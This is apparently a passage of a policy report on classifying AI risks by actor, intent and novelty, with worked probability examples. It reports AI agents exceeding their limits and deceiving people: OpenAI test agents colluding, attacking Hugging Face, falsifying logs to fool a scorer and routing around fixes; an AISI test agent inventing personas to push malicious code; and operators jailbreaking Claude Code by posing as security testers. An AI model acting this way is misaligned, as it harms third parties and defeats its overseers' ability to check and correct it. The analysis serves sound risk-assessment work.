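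Novices also did not use the models' full capabilities. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of 322 virology troubleshooting questions, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. Experts had averaged 22% on the portions they took. A skilled group might close much of the gap between 28% and 55%. The novice trial can therefore help assess what an untrained individual could do, but it is a poor guide to the abilities of a state laboratory or a group with trained biologists.

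### When an AI agent is an actor

An AI agent should be listed in the profile as a driving actor when its own choices move events towards harm. If it only carries out steps a person has specified, it is closer to a tool. Many cases mix the two.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

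Human operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided the attack into smaller tasks for Claude. They got around its safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. Claude then scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from scanning to attacking or to decide which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported false successes, such as obtaining passwords that did not work.

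These figures come from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could use to check them. If they are roughly right, the profile needs three of the draft's values: a state as sponsor, a group as operator, and an AI agent that chose many of the steps. Recording only the state would leave out the part of the operation that the provider could most easily interrupt, and recording only the agent would leave out the people who picked the targets and could start again with another model.

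The campaign also shows how an agent can affect the first part of the formula by letting a team attempt more attacks. A team that can attack three organisations a year by hand might attack thirty with agents doing most of the work. At the same success rate, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold. A trial that measures only whether people succeed at a given task would miss this kind of uplift.

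There is much less evidence of agents starting such projects themselves. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (Homeland Security Newswire) states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent independently starting a biological weapons project, obtaining the materials or releasing a pathogen. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) makes the broader claim that no software agent yet sets its own goals without an overall goal from its developers.

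But an agent doesn't need to invent its own goal to be a driving actor. The agents that deleted the hospital records were trying to free up storage space, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that people had set them. In biology, Homeland Security Newswire considers it a more realistic danger that an agent with a broad research aim, powerful tools and little supervision might take a dangerous step nobody asked for. An assessor can record that such an agent acted without settling whether it can intend harm. The Code's security rules similarly include AI models that copy themselves out of the provider's systems under "insider threats".

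### When no one drives the risk

The draft's wording for "none", that "no clear actor can be identified", could cover both risks with an unknown actor and risks that no single actor drives. If investigators can't tell who attacked a power station, there is still an attacker, so the profile should list the actor as "unknown". "None" is for risks that no single actor drives.

Researchers call these structural risks. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe popularised the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), where they argued that the usual division into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's decision. They wanted policymakers to also look further back, at the conditions in which people make these choices. In one of their examples, AI makes it easier to find a country's hidden nuclear missiles. Its leaders might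 then fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. War would become more likely even though nobody had misused the technology and nothing had malfunctioned.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classifies AI risks by accountability, based on whose actions led to a risk, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. One of its six types is "diffusion of responsibility", in which many people create the harm and none of them is uniquely accountable for it. The paper illustrates this type with a story about companies that gradually hand their management to AI. The companies trade more and more with each other, and their combined activity eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. Each step makes business sense, and a company that refuses to take it loses customers. The story shows that such a process is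 conceivable, but not how likely it is.

The same pattern can arise among AI agents. Darius and colleagues study emergent behaviour, which they define as behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its parts taken separately. In a scenario about an electricity network, trading agents copy one another's moves and make prices swing, or come to collude without any explicit agreement. These scenarios are exploratory, so they help an assessor list possible risks but are of little use for estimating how often the risks will occur.

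Ordinary behaviour can add up to a systemic risk. Suppose a million households have AI agents that charge their electric cars at the cheapest time of night, and each car draws 7 kilowatts for two hours. If every agent picks 2 a.m., demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, which could overload the network. The same charging would need only 1.75 gigawatts if it were spread evenly over eight hours. No household has acted unreasonably, and any one could stop charging without noticeably reducing demand.

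This suggests a test for "none". The assessor imagines replacing each actor in turn with a more careful one. If no single replacement would reduce the risk much, "none" is a fair entry. In the charging example, "none" is fair as long as households choose their agents from hundreds of small suppliers. But if one company supplies 60% of the agents, it could stagger their charging and cut the peak from 7 gigawatts to about 3.9. The profile should then name that company, even though each household behaves as before.

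### Whether "none" excuses the people who decide

Critics can object that attributing a systemic risk to no one is convenient for companies. Executives decide how much testing to do before a release, and investors decide what to fund. If a developer cuts its testing from eight weeks to two because a rival is about to release a model, someone approved the cut, and blaming "competitive pressure" for the resulting harm hides that decision.

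The objection correctly describes how people could abuse the label, but Critch and Russell's classification already partly addresses it. It has a separate type, "willful indifference", for cases in which a developer knows that its product does large-scale harm and carries on anyway. Such a company is an identifiable actor, even when it is under market pressure.

A structural risk may have no single actor driving it. Suppose five developers of similar size are all cutting their testing, and one returns to eight weeks of testing. Its own models become safer, but its customers may move to the other four, and the overall risk may hardly change. It would be inaccurate to name that developer as the driving actor. Replacing its chief executive would achieve little, but a rule that binds all five developers might work.

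An assessor should therefore record the driving actor and the people responsible separately, and if the driving actor is "none", should still record who could reduce the risk. In the charging case, that might be the network operator, which could offer different households different cheap hours. For the five developers, it would be a regulator or the developers acting together. Each developer also remains responsible for its own two weeks of testing, and the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to it whatever its competitors do.

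## Intent: deliberate harm, accident and misalignment

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* classified intent as either intentional or "unintentional (including misalignment)". In the hospital cases, the gang intends to lock the records, and nobody intends the AI agents to delete them. Intent can still be hard to classify, because each case can involve up to four parties with different aims. A developer trains the model, a deployer puts it to work in a product or organisation, a user gives it instructions, and the model may itself act towards some end.

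### Whose intent counts

In the gang's attack, the developer wants paying customers who keep to its terms, and the gang wants a ransom. If assessors recorded the developer's intent, they would label nearly every risk unintentional, because AI companies rarely intend to cause a disaster. Assessors should instead record the intent of the driving actor and name that actor, as in "gang: intentional". This also works when the driving actor is a deployer, such as a company that builds a legitimate developer's model into a service for defrauding pensioners.

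The distinction between deliberate harm and accident works less well when the driving actor is an AI agent. The draft defines misalignment relative to what developers and users intended. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of risks drawn from other researchers' lists, instead classifies a risk as intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. It records separately whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, so an AI system can cause an intentional one.

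The two approaches differ on harms that someone expects but doesn't want. Suppose a developer with 100 million users expects its chatbot to give one user in a million dangerous medical advice. It therefore expects to endanger 100 people, although it would much rather endanger none. Most people would call this harm unintentional, but on a plain reading of Slattery and colleagues' definition it is intentional, because the developer expected it while pursuing its business. Criminal lawyers similarly distinguish between causing a result on purpose and causing it knowingly.

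They also disagree about misalignment. When the hospital's agents delete records to free up storage space, the deletion is an expected outcome of pursuing their goal. An assessor who follows Slattery and colleagues could therefore call it intentional, while the draft's chairs would call it unintentional. Under either approach, the harm to patients is unintentional unless the agents had worked out that patients would suffer.

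A useful entry has to state separately whether the act was deliberate and whether the harm was. For the deletion case, it might read "The AI agent deliberately made the deletion but did not deliberately harm patients. No human intended the deletion or the harm." "Deliberate" here means only that the agent acted towards a goal, which testers can investigate.

### Combining actor and intent

With the act and the harm separated, an assessor can set the driving actor against intent in a grid. The examples below are invented.

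| Driving actor | Harm wanted | Act deliberate, harm not wanted | Act itself a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or organisation | Misuse: a gang locks hospital records for ransom | Indifference: a company keeps selling a product that it knows injures some users | Accident: an engineer sends out a faulty update |
| AI agent | Misalignment: an agent sabotages a rival system because the damage serves its goal | Misalignment: an agent deletes records to free up storage | Malfunction: an agent misreads a date and deletes the wrong file |
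| No single actor | Empty: anyone who wants the harm is an actor, even if unidentified | Structural risk: five competing developers all cut their testing | Structural risk: many banks' models make the same error at once |

When an AI agent wrongly deletes a file, an assessor can't tell from the outcome alone whether the agent malfunctioned or is misaligned. Blocking the deletion in a test can reveal more. An agent that misread a date will usually stop when the system refuses permission, and correcting the date removes the problem. An agent that is trying to free up storage may look for another way to delete the file, or find something else to delete.

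One incident can belong in two categories. The operators of the espionage campaign that used Claude misused it. If the agent had also attacked a company not on their target list, the incident's profile would need a second entry for misalignment, because catching the operators would not correct the agent's behavior.

### Why intent changes the probability estimate

Assessors can often treat accidents as rates. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the storage-clearing agents, and each has a 0.2% chance a year of losing its records to them. The expected number of losses is two a year, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. If half the hospitals install backups that always work, the expected number falls to one a year, because the backups don't raise the risk at the other hospitals.

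Attackers choose their targets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospitals have no working backups. An accident that strikes one hospital at random has a 5% chance of hitting one of those 50, but a gang that can identify them will almost always pick one.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* treats malicious and non-malicious risks separately. In the 2023 edition, officials estimated the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of other risks over five. For malicious risks, they weighed the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets.

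Attackers also respond to defences. In this invented example, gangs make 100 attempts a year to break into hospitals, either through their shared software, which works 30% of the time, or by tricking staff, which works 20% of the time. The gangs know these rates and choose the route that works more often. The table compares these attacks with two unrelated technical faults, one causing 30 failures a year and the other 20.

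| | Failures from two faults | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30, all through the software |
| Software route or first fault cut by 90% | 3 + 20 = 23 | 20, all by tricking staff |
| Both cut by 90% | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3, all through the software |

The software fix reduces the attacks only from 30 to 20, because the gangs switch routes. An assessor who treated the attacks as a rate would expect it to reduce them to 3. A much cheaper fix that lowered the software route's success rate from 30% to 20% would have worked just as well. Most of the benefit comes only when the hospitals protect both routes.

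Not all real attackers will switch routes. Some won't notice the new defence, and others will give up if the remaining route takes more money or effort. If attackers abandon 40 of the 100 attempts, successes fall to 12. Anyone estimating a malicious risk should therefore state how they expect attackers to respond.

Better data won't entirely solve the problem of estimating the probability of a deliberate attack. Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that terrorists research their options before they decide, and may act on information that defenders don't have. A defender's experts can therefore give the wrong probabilities even if they are unbiased and well calibrated. Brown and Cox recommended defences that work against a range of possible attacker choices.

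An AI agent that isn't trying to hurt anyone can be hard to stop for similar reasons. Suppose a test environment has ten possible exits, each with an independent 10% chance of having a flaw the agent can exploit. An agent that tries only one gets out 10% of the time. An agent that tries all ten gets out 65% of the time, and sealing one exit lowers this only to 61%. Training the agent to stop after its first failure would help far more.

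### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were persistent in this way in July 2026, when the company tested several models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

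These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

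Many of the agents had been given exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and within hours they found another way to generate the flags. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and their reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

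OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as something "that no human directed", but the agents' reasoning makes it hard to call the attack an accident. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, and joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. In an example given by OpenAI, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

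The agents also got around repairs. In early July, OpenAI's security team closed one of the routes that agents were exploiting and rebuilt the affected system, which wiped an earlier message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again in less than a day. These were newly started agents that had found another way around similar obstacles, rather than a single attacker returning.

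The entry for intent should have a date, like the entry for distribution, because it took time to establish the motive for the Hugging Face break-in. The company reported it to law enforcement before knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At that point a reasonable profile would have been "unknown actor, intentional". OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and Delangue, Hugging Face's chief, then said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". In late July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. By late August, Wijk and colleagues had concluded that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers.

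The August account has limits too. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, although the investigators stated that they had noted any redaction important to their conclusions. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not run the main model themselves, and they did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

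### Nineteen actions in the UK's tests

AISI had a smaller incident later the same month, while testing seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

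Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the deception to the agent's persistence with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. The mistake can't fully explain this behavior, because agents also went beyond the intended task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

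Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. These figures are hard to treat as general rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The test conditions were also unusual, since AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI cautions that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

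AISI also can't yet tell when the agent recognised that it was acting in the real world, or how far it treated the situation as a fictional test. If it believed the maintainer was part of the test, it did not intend to deceive a real person, though the maintainer would have received the same messages either way.

### Whether misalignment is "unintentional"

The draft's label, "unintentional", is accurate about the humans in both cases, since neither OpenAI nor AISI wanted its agents to attack outsiders. But the word can mislead an assessor into treating misalignment like a faulty part, with a failure rate that falls once engineers replace it. Unlike a faulty part, a misaligned agent can try another route when someone blocks the first.

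Unlike a machine that breaks down by accident, an AI agent can tamper with the logs used to assess it. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained records that agents had falsified, all on a small scale. The reasoning they saw was about fooling the automated scorer, never people. Anyone estimating a failure rate from such logs still has to allow for the possibility that the agents altered them.

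Opponents of the word "intentional" can answer that people who intend harm normally understand whom they are harming, and AISI can't establish that its agent did. Training may be enough to explain the behaviour. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, and that the training had then reinforced them. A model can repeat behaviour that was rewarded in training without any malice. Its written reasoning may also not fully show what produced its behaviour.

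This is a good argument against calling the agents malicious, but it doesn't justify treating them as faulty valves. To estimate probability, an assessor needs to know whether an agent will look for another route when a safeguard blocks the first. Testers can measure that without settling whether the agent has intentions in the human sense. A tendency that comes from training can be as persistent as one that comes from malice.

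The other worry is that saying the agents "decided" to attack Hugging Face may shift blame away from OpenAI, which built them, gave them impossible exercises and left them running for days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The company already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

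OpenAI also had considerable influence over how likely the behaviour was. ExploitGym had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. In a later test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software.

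This is strong evidence that OpenAI was responsible, but it doesn't make the agents' conduct accidental. Employers can be liable for what their staff do on purpose, and a developer can also be responsible for an agent that acts towards a goal. The profile can record both: "No human intended the attack. AI agents pursued it as a means to a goal and sought other routes when blocked. OpenAI was responsible for safeguards." The assessor can then leave the one-word label blank, or use the draft's "unintentional" and make clear that it refers to the humans.

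### How California and New York define AI conduct

California and New York have passed laws that cover harmful conduct by AI models without deciding whether models can intend it. California's SB 53 is in force, and its current text dates from 1 January 2026 (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

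The amendment brought New York's definition of "catastrophic risk" very close to California's, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Under both laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

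- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The comparison with a human lets a court consider what a model did without first deciding whether it has a mind. Intent still matters, because crimes such as theft normally depend on what the person meant to do. Suppose an agent moves $2 billion out of a bank's accounts. A human who did this to keep the money would be a thief, but not one who did it by mistake. The definition doesn't specify which human to imagine, so the assessor still has to look at what the agent was trying to achieve, and will probably rely on the same transcripts and reasoning as the investigators at OpenAI.

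New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amending bill, requires no such comparison for cyberattacks. It lists them beside the four crimes and doesn't define "cyberattack". The attack on Hugging Face seems to be the kind of conduct the clause describes, since no human was meaningfully supervising the agents when they broke in. Nobody has reported harm from it on the scale the definition requires.

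The bill is clearer about who is responsible for a model's conduct. It defines an AI model as a system that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", but its definition of a "person" covers only individuals, companies and other human organisations. The developer must publish safety plans and report incidents, whatever the model's objectives were.

A model's aims can still affect what the developer must report. The bill's list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model deceiving its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside tests designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the exception for tests probably would not cover the agents that falsified their transcripts. But those agents were trying to fool a scorer they thought was marking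 their work. A developer could argue that a scorer is not part of its controls or monitoring, and a regulator could reply that agents able to fool a scorer can probably fool those systems too.

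## Novelty: risks with and without precedent

Assessors ask whether a risk has a precedent because past cases are the simplest evidence of how often a harm happens and how bad it gets. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* defined neither "precedented" nor "unprecedented". The more detail used to describe an event, the more likely it is to count as new.

The gang's attack on the hospitals has many precedents among cyberattacks but few among attacks that used AI. The set of past cases with which an assessor compares a risk is called a reference class. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar to the risk but leaves fewer of them, and sometimes none.

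Choosing a reference class for each question usually works better than choosing one for the whole risk. Past ransomware attacks are a good guide to what happens to patients when a hospital loses its records, whoever wrote the malicious code, but a poor guide to the number of attacks next year, because a model may make attacks much cheaper. Only cases that involve AI models help predict whether the provider's filters will stop the gang. The profile might therefore list the harm to patients as precedented and the number of attacks as largely unprecedented.

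### New hazards, new routes and new scales

A risk can be new in at least three ways, and past cases are useful for different things in each.

| What is new | Example | What past cases help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | A pathogen unlike any known one | Very little, except by analogy |
| The route to a known harm | A novice makes a known pathogen with a model's help | Severity, but not frequency |
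| The scale of a known harm | A gang locks the records of hundreds of hospitals in one night | How each attack unfolds, but not the total harm |

The effect of scale is easy to underestimate because harm doesn't always grow in proportion to it. Suppose a region has ten equally busy hospitals. If one closes, each of the other nine has to take 11% more patients, which they can probably manage. If five close, each of the remaining five has to take twice as many patients as usual. Multiplying the harm from one closure by five would miss most of the damage.

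A risk can be new in several ways. AI agents that delete a hospital's records to free up storage cause a familiar harm in a new way. If the same agents did this in 500 hospitals on the same night, the scale would also be new.

### What a clean record can show

The more comparable trials pass without a feared harm, the stronger the reason to think it unlikely. A trial is one opportunity for the harm to occur, such as a month of use.

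Suppose the harm has the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a single event is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, we can set a 95% upper bound on p, its probability per trial. Any higher p would have made that record less than 5% likely. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

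| Trials without an event | 95% upper bound | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

The bound is only an upper limit on the risk, which may be much lower. After three clean trials, the true probability may be one in a million, but the record can't show it. If each trial is a month, 60 clean trials, or five years without a disaster, are still compatible with a monthly probability of 4.9%, which gives a 45% chance of at least one disaster in the sixth year.

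Rapid progress in AI makes this problem worse, because n should include only comparable trials. Suppose a company has offered AI models for 60 months and nobody has used them to shut down a power grid. If only the models from the last three months were capable of helping, the first 57 months don't count, so n is 3 and the upper bound is 63% a month. A company that releases a much more capable model every three months may never accumulate more than three comparable months.

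Growth in use also increases the number of events that a clean record can't rule out. Ten million uses without an event give an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million on the probability of an event per use. If people use the model 100 million times the following year, that bound allows up to 30 expected events.

The trials may not be independent either. Sixty hospitals running the same model with the same hidden flaw are closer to one trial than to 60. A clean record may also reflect events that monitors missed. If they would notice only half of all events, the upper bound roughly doubles when n is large.

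When a record is this weak, assessors have to rely more on tests of the model, knowledge of how the harm would occur and expert judgement. The recitals of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* invoke the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available data. They ask providers to extrapolate from trends in adoption and research when identifying risks, which means considering expected models as well as past ones.

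### Thresholds for unprecedented harm

Some AI companies make their strictest rules depend on novelty. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track most closely is that the risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of, for example, 2021 and no access to frontier AI. The definition of the outcome includes its scale, its cost and the kind of actor responsible, so a known harm can count as net new if AI makes it far cheaper to cause or puts it within reach of novices.

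OpenAI again uses novelty to separate its two thresholds. A capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means. It is "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new means of severe harm "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing High capabilities. For Critical ones, it also requires them during development and commits to halting further development until it has specified what the safeguards must be.

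In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the US health authorities' most dangerous class. A model would also be Critical if it could run laboratory equipment and make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human help, even if the agent were already known and only the lack of human involvement were unprecedented.

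The first model to reach Critical did so in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the designation. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

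Whether Astra's abilities are "unprecedented" depends on what they are compared with. No earlier attacker could exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems with so little human work. But attackers were exploiting such flaws long before Astra, so a sceptic could call its abilities a large increase in an existing danger, which is how OpenAI defines High. A company with only the general definitions could argue at length about which label applies. OpenAI avoids much of that argument by writing a specific test for each field, and Astra's abilities closely match the Critical test for cybersecurity.

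The 2025 framework may not last much longer. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate document on its legal obligations that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, the announcement that Astra had reached Critical still linked to OpenAI's page on the 2025 version.

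Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, although it found that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Thresholds for novel weapons, such as CB-2, are harder to test than thresholds for known ones, such as CB-1. A biologist can check a model's instructions for growing a known pathogen against published methods, but a design for a new pathogen has no published equivalent, and nobody can responsibly make the pathogen to find out whether it works. Testers have to use substitutes, such as harmless design tasks of similar difficulty, so a judgement that a model has not crossed CB-2 is probably less certain than the same judgement about CB-1.

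### Models that resemble an earlier one

European regulators reduce the work for providers of models that are not very new. In the first draft of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chairs wrote that providers had less need for comprehensive measures if a new model was likely to have the same high-impact capabilities as models that others had already deployed safely. In the final Code, this idea became a formal comparison between a new model and a "safe reference model".

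A reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know the model well and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the provider foresees no materially different risk scenario;
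- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
- the provider knows of no other difference, for example in design, propensities or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

The provider must still identify the risks and test the model itself, but it can skip the independent external evaluation for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider no longer has to update its report to the AI Office every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

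These rules save effort where a new test would probably repeat an old result. They work less well for propensities, because two models with equal benchmark scores can behave very differently when a task becomes impossible. The rules require only that the provider not know of any such difference, and external evaluators are among the people most likely to find one. A model that became more inclined to cheat during training could therefore qualify if the provider's own tests missed the change.

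### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Each of these comparisons depends on a baseline. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the baseline central to the debate about open-weight models by arguing, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), that assessors should measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of closed models or existing technology such as web search. If a library book explains how to pick a lock as well as a chatbot does, the chatbot's marginal risk is close to zero. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

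Without a comparison to existing technology, an assessor could blame AI for every crime in which someone used it. But existing technology soon includes last year's AI. Suppose the tools of 2021 lead to one successful attack a year, and ten models appear in succession, each making success 10% more likely than the model before. Every developer can truthfully claim to have added only 10%, but together the ten models have raised the expected number of attacks to about 2.6 a year.

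A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, would reveal this increase. But the framework also contains a moving baseline, because OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

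These conditions prevent a straightforward race to the bottom, but they don't fully solve the problem. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 50%. Because attackers can use the rival's model, OpenAI could cut its figure to 60% with little effect on the overall risk and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival later improved to 95%, attackers would return to OpenAI, whose weaker safeguards would now matter a great deal. OpenAI would then have to restore its safeguards quickly.

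The Code's comparison can drift too. Providers may disregard minor increases in capability, and a similarly safe model that has completed the full assessment can serve as the reference for the next one. Ten successive increases of 3% would therefore compound to 34%. An assessor can guard against this by comparing each new model with both the latest alternative and a fixed baseline year. The first comparison shows what withholding the model would achieve, and the second shows how much danger has built up.

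### Looking for risks nobody has listed

Even if a risk is unprecedented, someone may have already identified it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong, which excludes dangers that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure.

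OpenAI's "research categories", which cover capabilities the company considers potentially dangerous but can't yet measure well enough to track fully, partly address Mowshowitz's objection. One of them, "long-range autonomy", concerns a model that carries out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI published this category in April 2025, 15 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so this kind of attack had been foreseen, though it had little precedent. The objection still applies to dangers missing from both lists.

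One way to find risks without precedent is open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave without following a fixed set of questions. A fixed test finds only the problems its designer thought of. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires some open-ended testing for each systemic risk, to look for unexpected behaviour and abilities. Because this testing starts from a risk the provider has already identified, testers also need some time with no assigned risk.

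Even imaginative testers will miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, a team that runs 100 sessions has a 99% chance of never seeing it. Ten million sessions after release would produce it about 1,000 times. This is why the Code also requires monitoring after release. It suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws and watching public forums for new patterns of use.

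A quicker method is to combine known sources of risk. The Code's 37 sources make 666 pairs, and a team that spent a minute on each could go through them in about 11 hours. Most pairs won't reveal a new risk, but "colluding with other AI models" together with "lack of appropriate infrastructure security" comes quite close to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The open-source maintainer who refused malicious code from an agent in AISI's tests probably prevented a serious incident, depending on who would have installed the code. Suppose a provider records 30 near misses in a year and no serious incidents. If each near miss had an independent 5% chance of becoming a serious incident, the chance of having none was only 21%,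 so the clean record was largely luck.

The Code requires providers to consider near misses when they identify risks. If a near miss materially undermines the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the provider must update its report on that model and give the AI Office the new version. The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but has none specifically for near misses. The number of reported near misses may rise simply because staff have become more willing to report them, and a provider that treats every increase as a failure will discourage staff from reporting.

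### After the first incident

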